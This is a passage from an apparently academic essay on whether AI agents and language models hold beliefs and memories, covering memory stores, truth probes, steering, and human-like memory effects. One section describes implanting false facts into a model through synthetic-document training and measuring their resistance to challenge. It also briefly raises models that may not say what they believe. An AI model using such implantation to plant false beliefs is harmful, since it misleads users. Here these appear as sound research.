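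Other notes are better candidates for endorsement. A Smallville reflection is in the memory stream because the model drew a conclusion and cited its grounds. Anthropic advises that an agent record a software feature as complete only after testing it end to end. An agent that follows this advice writes the note because the feature passed a test. This is close to what Otto did, except that he accepted the address consciously. Someone who doesn't require endorsement to be conscious can say that a system endorses a sentence when it stores the sentence as a result of checking or reasoning.

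By that standard, the agent's own tested conclusions would count as beliefs, but a forwarded email in the same store wouldn't. The standard also makes belief depend on history again, since two files with the same words could have different origins. But developers can record where each note came from, and if the agent treats its own conclusions differently from forwarded emails, the difference in origin becomes a difference in present role.

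### Who would hold the belief?

If a stored note can be a belief, it must be someone's belief. Smart and colleagues doubt that Digital Andy's notes belong to the model. Otto opens his own notebook because he wants to see an exhibition, but Digital Andy's model never looks anything up. A separate program receives the question, searches the store, calls the model and passes on the answer. One could equally describe the model as the program's tool. The three authors disagree about how much this matters. It matters less for systems in which the model determines when to search, as Claude does when it issues a request to view a file.

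Even then, the model is a poor candidate for the belief's owner. The same model can serve many users, and one user's notes may put the museum on 53rd Street while another's put it on 60th. If both notes are the model's beliefs, it believes that the museum is in two places. The contradiction disappears if each belief belongs to the model together with one user's notes, just as two people can disagree without either contradicting themselves.

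A store can also outlast a model. Digital Andy works with several of OpenAI's models, and switching between them requires no change to the store. If the system keeps a belief after a switch, that belief can't belong to the old model. Otto's case is different, because nobody would think that replacing Otto and keeping his notebook would preserve his beliefs.

Harris (2019), in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*, argues that in Otto's own case the believer is the larger system. He uses Aizawa's example of a student, Otis, who copies his chemistry textbook onto cards and reads the answers off them in an exam. Otis doesn't know much chemistry, even if he always carries the cards and uses them outside exams, but Harris says that a distinct agent made up of Otis and his cards may know it. He adds that the notebook compensates for Otto's Alzheimer's disease without curing it. If the notebook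 were part of Otto himself, he would no longer have a poor memory.

In reply to Miyazono's similar proposal, Milojevic argued that the man with the notebook is psychologically continuous with the man before he had it, and is therefore the same person. Harris answers that on his view the man and the larger system are two agents, both continuous with the earlier Otto, so continuity can't show that Otto is the larger system.

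Most of these difficulties arise because Otto already had a mind before he used a notebook. Without the notebook he would still have a language, desires and thousands of other beliefs, so it seems natural to ask whether the address is one of his beliefs. Isabella had a memory stream from the start, and removing it would leave only a model that could just as well run Klaus or Maria. Harris therefore has no earlier Isabella to distinguish from the larger system, which is why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can treat the stream as an ordinary part of her, as Inga's memory is part of Inga.

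The agent's case is also harder because we can't assume that the notes' reader is a thinker. Whether a model has beliefs of its own depends on what its weights contain and how the model uses that content. If it has none, the notes can't count as beliefs by being part of a mind that already exists, and the model, memory store and software together would have to meet the standard for being a thinker.

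Ascribing beliefs to combined systems can also have strange results. ChatGPT users can start a temporary chat that doesn't use their stored memories. If a user's stored memories have included for months that she is vegetarian, then on this view, switching from an ordinary chat to a temporary one means talking to a different system, which has never believed she is vegetarian. Most people would instead say that one assistant knows about her diet but can't use the knowledge in a temporary chat. That requires an account of what makes the two chats parts of one assistant.

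### Remembering an event or reading about it

In Smallville, a character called Sam meets Latoya in a park, and she tells him about her photography project. When they meet again, he asks how the project is going. The program has retrieved a note about the first meeting and given it to the model. Sam may remember the meeting, or he may only have the information that it took place.

The argument that the character remembers the meeting rests on the note's origin and effects. The program wrote the note at the time, because of the meeting, and kept it for the same character. It now leads him to greet Latoya as someone he has met. He has to read the note, but Clark's Martians also remember by reading. On a coarse account of event memory, a system remembers an event if the event produced a record in the system that later guides its behaviour.

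The case against is that Sam is like Otto reading his diary. Suppose Otto reads in his diary that he visited the museum last spring and enjoyed it. He trusts the entry and can answer questions about the visit, but he would naturally say that he doesn't remember it, like the man who knows only from his parents that he once went up the CN Tower. Sam's model is in the same position at every call. Its weights didn't change when Sam met Latoya, and it would have responded in the same way to a note that someone had made up.

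Xie and colleagues come closest to testing for something more than information. They required a system to recover an event together with its emotion, and found that it could easily recover one without the other. When the system searched by emotional similarity alone, it recovered the right emotion for 28.7% of the questions but the right event for only 4.4%. When it searched by factual content and picked the wrong text, the emotion was still right in 107 of 313 cases. An agent could therefore correctly tell a user that she was overjoyed to win her first award, but base this on a note about the day she passed a test.

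These tests show that a fitting emotional tone is no evidence that an agent has found the right record. The emotion in them is a label such as "joy" attached to a stranger's comment, so a perfect score would mean only that the software had kept labels and events together. Anyone who thinks event memory must include a feeling of reliving would need other evidence to judge whether an agent has it.

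Copying is a harder test for someone who doesn't require that feeling. Engineers could give Sam's entire memory stream to a new character, Sam Two, who runs on the same model and has never met anyone. Sam Two would greet Latoya and answer every question about the park just as Sam would. Both of them remember the meeting if remembering depends only on the role the notes play now, but only Sam does if it also depends on having been there. Either way, both *believe* that the meeting took place, if notes can be beliefs at all, because believing it doesn't require having been there.

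## Tests for beliefs inside language models, 2021 to 2026

Correct answers about the museum don't show whether a language model has a state that plays the role of a belief or only a collection of unconnected shortcuts. But researchers can examine a language model much more closely than they can examine a person. They can record every number it computes, alter some of those numbers, train it on a falsehood, or ask it the same question a thousand times without its remembering that it was asked before.

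Many of the tests use *activations*, the temporary numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) suggest that a model's weights hold its standing representations and that its activations are the occurrent ones. On this view, a model nobody is using is like Inga asleep, and its activations when somebody asks about the museum are like her thinking of the address. A test of activations can therefore detect a belief only while the model is using it.

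### Whether predicting words rules out beliefs

Some critics argue that language models don't really know anything, because developers train them to predict the next word of a text and they only ever continue sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this argument confuses what training rewards with how a system achieves it. Natural selection rewarded leaving descendants rather than having true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things. A model might likewise predict text better if it distinguished true sentences from false ones. This reply shows only that a model could have beliefs, so whether it does still has to be tested.

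Another objection is that models memorize answers and extend them with shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein respond by citing a small model that researchers trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2. At first the model got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got new sums right too, because it had developed a general method that amounts to adding angles around a circle. Training can therefore replace memorized answers with a more general method, though one small model doing one kind of sum doesn't show how a large model stores addresses.

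A further objection is that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When an islander describes a new invention, a catapult, the octopus can't understand what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what to say about the octopus, but they think it might form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that many models now process images as well as text. For a functionalist, the objection matters only if the role of a belief requires perceiving what the belief is about, but Inga could believe that the museum is on 53rd Street just from reading about it.

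### What a probe can read

To build a truth probe, researchers give a model many statements that they know to be true or false and record its activations for each. The probe receives the activations and the labels "true" and "false", but never the statements themselves. A linear probe learns a multiplier for each activation and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and w₁ to wₙ and b are numbers the probe learns. The probe labels a statement "true" if its score is positive and "false" if it is negative. If a model had only two activations, the probe might learn the rule 2h₁ − h₂. A statement with activations 3 and 1 would then score 5 and count as true, and one with activations −1 and 2 would score −4 and count as false. The multipliers w₁ to wₙ define a direction in the space of activations, and statements further along it get higher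 scores.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separated clear truths from lies with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. In later layers, the information either disappeared or took a form that a linear probe couldn't detect. A model may therefore give a wrong answer even though its earlier activations distinguished the right one.

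A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein explain the difference with Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without describing the board or the rules. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from that list. The researchers therefore altered the activations to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

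Some probing studies use the word "belief" in a narrower sense. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary language models read sequences of symbols from 40 processes that move between several hidden states. A *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the symbols so far, such as 70%, 20% and 10%. Linear probes trained on 1,000 positions in a sequence recovered the belief states at the other 4,000 much better than they recovered shuffled or random ones. For one of the processes, however, a linear probe can't distinguish the belief state from a prediction of the next symbol. Even where it can, the result concerns only a model's estimate of what is producing its input. This estimate responds to evidence, which is one part of the belief role, but Inga's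 belief also has to combine with her desires and her other beliefs.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein list four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. Each condition is a matter of degree.

| Condition | Example of passing | Example of failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** what the probe reads is mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs | The probe is right about over 80% of common facts | Accuracy falls to 40–60% when the test includes sentences with "not" |
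| **Coherence:** the readings are consistent with one another | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both come out true |
| **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works across subjects | A direction that separates truths from falsehoods about cities does the same for plants | The direction works for numbers but not for cities |
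| **Use:** the model relies on the representation to produce its output | Pushing "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood makes answers about the two numbers worse | The same change makes no difference to the answers |

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did very well on the researchers' own statements, none of which contained a negation. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested these probes on negated sentences and found that they did little better than chance, even after some training on other negated sentences.

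Later research suggests a reason. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions related to truth in place of one. One direction is general, while the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. A simplified example shows how this could mislead a probe:

| Sentence | General direction | Direction affected by negation | Sum |
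|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| "Penguins can fly" (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| "Penguins cannot fly" (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Training a probe only on the two affirmative sentences doesn't favor one direction over the other. If the probe adds the two directions together, it will classify both affirmative sentences correctly but will be unable to tell whether the negative ones are true or false. That failure would be due to the probe, and the model might still distinguish truth from falsehood.

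One of the four conditions, accuracy, can't be part of the functional role of each belief, because people have false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because true beliefs should help to explain a model's success, and because researchers can only check a probe against facts they already know. They considered requiring the probe's readings to be reasonable instead, since a model trained on false texts might have false but sensible beliefs. They decided that reasonableness would be much harder to test.

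Uniformity has more to do with the realizer. A system could store facts about numbers in one way and facts about cities in another, and still use both as Inga uses her beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that such a system would have beliefs in some sense, but think researchers would find it hard to study. Requiring uniformity would add a condition that a coarse role doesn't contain.

Coherence and use are closer to the coarse role, because beliefs are supposed to combine with one another and affect what a system does. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a system's probabilities for even and odd should add up to 1. But many things besides belief could pass this test. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes mainly by rewarding consistency, and Herrmann and Levinstein object that such a probe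 might instead have found something like "most Westerners believe this".

Tests of use have been narrow. In one experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, researchers asked a model whether a statement was true, altered the activations that seemed to encode its truth, and checked whether "True" became a less likely answer. Inga's belief about the museum affects much more than whether she says "true" when someone states the address. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that nobody has a comprehensive test, because nobody understands well enough how a whole model produces its output. The effect a belief should have on the output also depends on the model's aims. A model that was trying to deceive someone would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one, but would say different things.

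Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. They applied linear probes to the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that every layer adds to, and to single *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, so they did well on accuracy. To test use, Mendozza and Søgaard *steered* the models by shifting their activations along the direction a probe had found:

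new activations = old activations + α × direction

Steering reliably changed what the models went on to do, but coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. This is less impressive than if a probe trained only on statements about cities had worked on statements about plants. The results were especially promising for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, including minimal functionalism.

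This is good evidence that something in these models tracks truth and affects their output. But the models did less well on coherence, which is one of the few things that even a coarse theory like minimal functionalism requires. Steering along a general direction for truth also differs from changing one belief. When Inga learns that the museum has moved, her beliefs about penguins stay the same. A closer test would change only the museum's address in the model and check which other answers changed.

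### Changing one fact

Researchers can try to edit facts in a model by altering its weights. Nicola De Cao, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov published a method for this in 2021, and others soon followed. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *Believe It or Not* that earlier tests mostly checked whether an edited model repeated the new fact and drew simple logical conclusions from it. They set out to measure how deeply a model believed the fact.

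They chose 24 statements that varied in plausibility. Some concerned events too recent for the model's training data, such as a report that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others misreported older events, made technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) or contradicted basic science (gravity follows an inverse cube law). The researchers tried to implant each one in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

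- **Prompting.** They placed a persuasive message in the context, choosing the best of 20 that another model had written.
- **Direct editing.** They used an existing technique, AlphaEdit, to change the weights associated with particular claims.
- **Document training.** They trained the model further on 40,000 documents that assumed the statement was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. A language model wrote the documents, which included news articles and textbook passages.

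One of the false statements was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the altered model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. After prompting or document training, the model usually gave answers consistent with the false temperature. A model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing worked poorly and often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest.

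This resembles the updating that Weiskopf requires of beliefs, and it is the best evidence so far that a language model's answers can change together. However, the researchers generated the training documents from descriptions, each several paragraphs long, that included the false statement and its likely consequences. The model may therefore have learned some of the related answers directly from the training. A stricter test would teach the model only that the museum had moved and then ask about its café. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers left out any it found ambiguous, so the results cover only answers that clearly fitted one version of the facts.

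Older evidence points the other way. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the *reversal curse*, reported by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, in which a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that requires "B is A". If Inga knows the address of the Museum of Modern Art, she can usually say which museum is there. Slocum and colleagues trained their model on thousands of varied documents and found that this variety was a main reason the new facts spread so well. A fact that appears in training in only one form may spread much less.

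### Does a belief have to survive an argument?

The researchers challenged the model in three ways. They warned it that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false statement, and had a second model argue against the statement for four turns. After document training, the model kept nearly all its new opinions except some that contradicted basic science. After prompting, it often abandoned them. Making a document-trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 *tokens* (words or parts of words), also had almost no effect.

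The document-trained models were not always consistent. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. A belief should be available for both purposes, so this model only partly fills the coarse role.

Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief, but philosophers also expect beliefs to respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that a state isn't a belief unless its owner can change it when there is strong evidence against it. By that standard, a model that keeps answering 450°F after being given a good argument against it seems a weaker candidate for having a belief than one that changes its answer. But a person who had read the same thing in thousands of sources wouldn't usually give it up after one conversation either, and would often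 be right not to.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that Helton's argument need not exclude language models, because models respond to evidence in their context even though their weights normally stay fixed during use. The experiments on prompting support this, since a single message changed the model's answers to related questions at once. But such a change is temporary and easily overturned, whereas a lasting change to the weights took tens of thousands of documents. If Inga hears once that the museum has moved, she will adjust her plans and still remember the move next week, but a language model needs a memory store to do both.

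In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers tried to make statements in the context more persuasive. They trained a model on documents paired with tagged statements of the facts the documents assumed, with 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the facts when challenged over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact were more resistant.

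### Whose belief does the model state?

A model that gives up a claim as soon as someone objects may only have been acting as if the claim were true. Ordinary truth probes don't distinguish this from belief. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on general knowledge and applied it to statements implanted by prompting or by document training. In both cases, the probe usually classified the false statement as true and the real fact as false.

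They then trained a probe specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these facts at a time and tested it on the one left over. The probe caught most of the falsehoods, but of those implanted by training on synthetic documents, it missed all the ones about very recent events and three of the five about earlier events. Where it succeeded, it may have detected traces of the documents' wording rather than disbelief, because the documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Under a coarse role, such a difference inside the model matters only if it affects how the model uses the information.

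Models also have to represent beliefs that aren't their own. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined stories in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. The researchers found that these models use the same internal "slot" for a colour in both cases, and that a separate mechanism, which they call routing, selects the colour that answers the question.

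*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* tested this by transferring the contents of the slot between the two kinds of question. According to the project page, this moved the answer 95% of the way to the other colour in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, compared with a baseline of 3%. Transferring the routing signal moved it at most 16% of the way.

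A researcher who finds "blue" in the slot therefore can't tell from this alone whether the model treats the cup as blue or only represents Anna as thinking so. People commonly represent both. Inga can know that her neighbour thinks the museum is on 51st Street, and say so when asked about him, but still walk to 53rd because she believes it is there. Similarly, to find out what a model itself believes, researchers have to look for information that guides its decisions when nobody is asking about a character.

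### Predicting decisions from a single number

Interpretationists ascribe beliefs to a system when doing so makes rational sense of its behaviour, so on their view its internal workings don't matter directly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether ascribing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do, but they leave open whether interpretationism is right.

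The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the secret werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. Each case was presented with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, for example that a certain player was the werewolf, and 13 asked for a decision.

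Twelve of the decisions came in groups of three that should all have the same answer. Suppose a bet pays *r* points if the player is the werewolf and costs 1 point if she isn't. If *p* is the probability that she is, the expected gain is:

rp − (1 − p)

This is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(r + 1). A model should therefore accept only if *p* is above one third when *r* = 2, or above one fifth when *r* = 4. A model that assigns a probability of 30% should refuse the first bet and accept the second. The other two versions gave the threshold directly, or described missing a werewolf as *r* times as bad as accusing an innocent player.

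Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each model had a single degree of belief about each case, *z*, somewhere between 0 and 1. They related it to each yes-or-no decision as follows, where *P* is the probability that the model says yes:

log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β log[z / (1 − z)]

They required β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

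For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. They remained accurate for an area and a type of wording that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit the formula. The answer to a single request for a probability also captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

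Weaker models did much worse, and wording affected them more. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't described as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, came close to the thresholds it was given. At least in these settings, strong models meet one requirement of the coarse role well, because the same estimate guides many different decisions.

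A model could report its probabilities reliably and still be wrong about its reasons for a decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two options described by several graded attributes. They then compare the attribute a model reports as most important with the one that best explains its choices.

Success on these tests is also limited as evidence of belief. A simple program that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with whatever threshold the user typed in would pass perfectly. Few people would say it believed anything, because its risk score couldn't combine with other information or serve any other purpose. An interpretationist might reply that the program's behaviour is too simple for talk of beliefs to be useful. A common-sense functionalist would want to know what happens inside, as with Block's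 lookup machine. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and remain sceptical. They add that they tested only isolated decisions, not longer tasks.

### Belief that depends on the conversation

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a degree of belief belongs to a model in general or to the model in one conversation. They had a Gemma 3 model and a DeepSeek model reason about each case several times, and after each round of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. For a given case, about half the variation in the answers depended on which round of reasoning came before. Answers given after one round still helped predict the model's decisions after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same round.

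We would expect this of something that thinks before it answers. Inga might also reach different conclusions on two occasions if she noticed different clues, but unlike a model without a memory store, she would remember the first occasion.

Small changes in a question can produce quite different behaviour in a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a session of chess and a session of poetry involve two agents. The other is that the model has one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

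The first reply fits the results on reasoning, but it implies that agents so short-lived have few ordinary standing beliefs. The second reply needs independent support, because otherwise any inconsistency could count as a lie. Probes might provide that support by showing that a model's activations stay the same while its answers change. Both replies are less necessary for the capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study than for weaker ones, because the capable models' decisions depended less on wording.

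### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes, however accurate, can identify beliefs, partly because researchers choose in advance what to look for. Probes on Othello-GPT gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled squares by color or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was or the opponent. Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect what experts accept or what sounds reasonable.

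Their main objection is that a probe can't distinguish believing something from merely *accepting* it, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting. For example, Inga might book a museum ticket in advance because she accepts that the museum will be full, without believing that it will be. If tickets were expensive, she would stop accepting it, even if she had learned nothing new about the crowds. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Both can guide behaviour and cohere with other states, so both could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

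They also argue that a probe could not easily reveal whether a model's beliefs were *fragmented*, so that it believed one thing in one context and something else in another. They therefore want researchers to first observe behaviour in many settings, with different evidence and stakes, and then use probes to help explain it.

Smolin and Wilder's results partly answer the worry about acceptance. The researchers varied the stakes, making one kind of mistake from twice to 19 times as bad as the other, and for the strongest models the same degree of belief predicted decisions across that range. If the models had merely been accepting things, their estimates should have shifted with the stakes. However, the stakes were only imaginary points. The model that used a false law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another is a clear example of fragmentation. Finding this inconsistency required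 a test of behaviour, as Friedman and Duede would expect.

A coarse functional role supports their general point, because it includes what a state does across many situations. It also explains why behaviour isn't all that matters. Probes and steering can show that the same internal state underlies several answers, and the lookup machine has no such shared state.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similarly divided view. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that it is still unclear whether the models have robust dispositions to act. They argue that producing text can be a way of acting, since we can imagine a person who lived entirely through written messages and still had beliefs. Agents that write software provide better evidence than chat does, because they divide a large task into steps, run tests, and change their plans when something fails.

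They see three complications. Users set an agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of the last, and an agent's behaviour depends on a mixture of training and instructions that may not add up to one coherent set of aims. The first is not decisive, since people also form beliefs while pursuing goals an employer has given them. Memory stores already deal with the second for some agents. The third is harder to answer. If an agent treats a failed test as a reason to change its code, but ignores the same failure when a user phrases the request differently, it is hard to say what the agent believes about the code.

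## Human memory and belief effects in language models, 2023 to 2026

Psychofunctionalists take the role of belief from scientific psychology, so a model could pass every test of accuracy, coherence and use and still not meet their standard. For decades this standard had little content. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, admit that earlier psychofunctionalists seemed to offer only one law of belief, roughly that people do what they think will get them what they want. They attribute this to the fact that philosophers such as Block and Fodor followed cognitive psychology closely, while the relevant experiments were in social psychology.

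### Laws of belief from social psychology

Their main example is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when something conflicts with what they believe. In 1959 the psychologists Festinger and Carlsmith had people turn knobs for no purpose, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. The people paid $1 later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so people who lied for $1 had evidence that they were dishonest. This conflicted with their belief that they were good, and they removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task was fun.

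People can change their preferences to fit their choices without noticing. If someone ranks twelve albums and then chooses between two he ranked about equally, he will later rank the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. The change is considerably larger in patients with amnesia, who can't form new explicit memories.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum list several other laws. People acquire beliefs automatically, avoid information that reflects badly on their beliefs, and become more confident of something just by thinking about it. Even a claim that someone rejected because of its source can become more convincing over time, as the person stops associating it with that source.

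On their theory, a belief is a stored mental representation that obeys laws like these. They argue against the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks believing something is just having suitable dispositions to act and feel. They see no obvious reason why an unexercised disposition would grow stronger, whereas a stored representation might.

### GPT-J learns a list

The laws of memory are easier to test in a language model than the laws of belief. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (Janik, 2023) tested GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion weights, on lists of up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar". Each prompt continued with two sentences about having coffee and going for a walk, then ended with an unfinished sentence about Paul. The model was correct if it gave "guitar" a higher probability than any other noun. Across 150 trials, it did best on facts near the beginning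 and end of the list, showing both primacy and recency effects.

GPT-J resembled people in other ways too. It recalled Paul's guitar more often if the list included the details that the guitar was electric and that he played it in a garage band. Repeating the list improved recall more after a gap than immediately. When Janik filled the gap with repeated "Humpty Dumpty", recall declined slowly. A list of ten new facts reduced it more, especially if they were about the same people. Psychologists likewise think people forget more because of interference from other material than because memories fade.

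Janik claims only a qualitative match, and the recency effect shows why that limit matters. In Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment, 30 seconds of counting removed people's advantage for the last few words. GPT-J kept its advantage after the sentences about coffee, but lost it when the gap contained the occupations of the people on the list. Nobody knows how much text corresponds to 30 seconds of counting. The explanation for people, that a short-term store has emptied, doesn't easily apply to GPT-J, because the whole list was still in its context when it answered.

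The effects also varied between models. In the Pythia family, a set of models of different sizes, every model showed primacy but only some showed recency, and the smallest showed no recency.

### Old values that get in the way

Rupert's example of married couples who divorce and remarry illustrated negative transfer, which psychologists also call *proactive interference*. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a similar test for language models. A model reads text in which 46 categories keep receiving new values. For example, the value of "visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, then seascape. The model must give the latest value for each category.

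The researchers varied the number of values per category, *n*, from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly as follows, where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that differ between models:

accuracy ≈ a − b log n

Accuracy therefore falls by about the same number of percentage points each time *n* doubles. If a model lost 12 points per doubling and scored 90% with 10 values, it would score 78% with 20 and 66% with 40. Many of the wrong answers were earlier values of the right category, as when someone calls John's new wife Sally.

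People also experience this interference, but in earlier experiments that Wang and Sun cite, people's accuracy levels off. The usual explanation is that people discard outdated associations as they learn new ones, and being told to forget helps them. Telling the models to forget improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 values per category. It also made the models more likely to choose values from just before the instruction. A fake exchange in which the model seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier values worked much better. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values as it normally did with 30 to 45.

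New information can also make old information harder to recall. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested interference in both directions in 39 models by asking for either the first value in a category or the latest. With 3 values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300 values, it was 25% for the first and 3% for the latest.

All 39 models were better overall at giving the first value. People usually show the opposite pattern, in which new learning disrupts old learning more than old disrupts new. Chattaraj and Raj note that this can change if people have practised the old material for long enough.

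The difference varied greatly between models. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 got 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 178 and 170. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the weakness to the models' architecture. They found that larger models were no better at resisting old values, whereas Wang and Sun had found that they were. The Claude result suggests that developers can nearly eliminate the weakness, whatever its cause.

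By Rupert's standard, a language model's context is a much better candidate for memory than Otto's notebook, because most of these models show a great deal of negative transfer. An agent's memory store is like the notebook as long as its notes stay in a file. But once software puts a long series of outdated notes into the context, the model is likely to suffer interference.

### Why the first facts have an advantage

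Janik considers two explanations for the resemblance between models and people. The models' architecture might work somewhat like human memory, or people might write in ways that suit their own memories, so that models trained on their writing learn the same patterns. He favours the second, which is a kind of imitation.

A fact's position in the context may also give it an advantage for reasons unrelated to human memory. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, a restriction called *causal masking*. In a list of 20 facts, the first can therefore affect how the model processes the other 19, while the last can't affect how it processes any of the others. By the time the model reaches the question, the first fact may have influenced much of what it has computed about the list.

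*Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes an experiment that supports this explanation of primacy. The researchers trained two models to recall a list in any order. One, a recurrent network that takes in items one after another, recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly. The other, T5, can use the items before and after each item as it processes the list. It showed no primacy effect and was about equally likely to start its recall anywhere in the list. Both models had the same task, so the task can't explain this difference.

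Recency seems to depend more on training. The same researchers found that it fits the training data, where the information a model needs is often in the most recent text. This is closer to Janik's explanation. But recency can also have a more mechanical cause. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports both effects in Mamba, a language model that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier words. Older information in the summary decays exponentially, which favours whatever came last.

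To separate imitation from position, researchers could vary the training text and the direction of reading independently:

| Model | Prediction if primacy comes from imitating human text | Prediction if primacy comes from position |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only forwards, trained on computer-generated lists | No primacy | Primacy |
| Reads in both directions, trained on human writing | Primacy | No primacy |

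The recurrent network's result is close to the first row's prediction for position. But it doesn't rule out a mechanism shared with people, who also hear a list in order and may silently repeat the early words while they listen to the later ones. A further experiment could prevent this rehearsal in people, and stop a model from using the early facts while it processes the later ones. If primacy disappeared in both cases, the two mechanisms would be alike at a fairly abstract level, even though only one involves rehearsal.

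### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for something like cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution in statistics. They then told it that the next task was unrelated, and to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. The model used seven-point scales to rate Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision.

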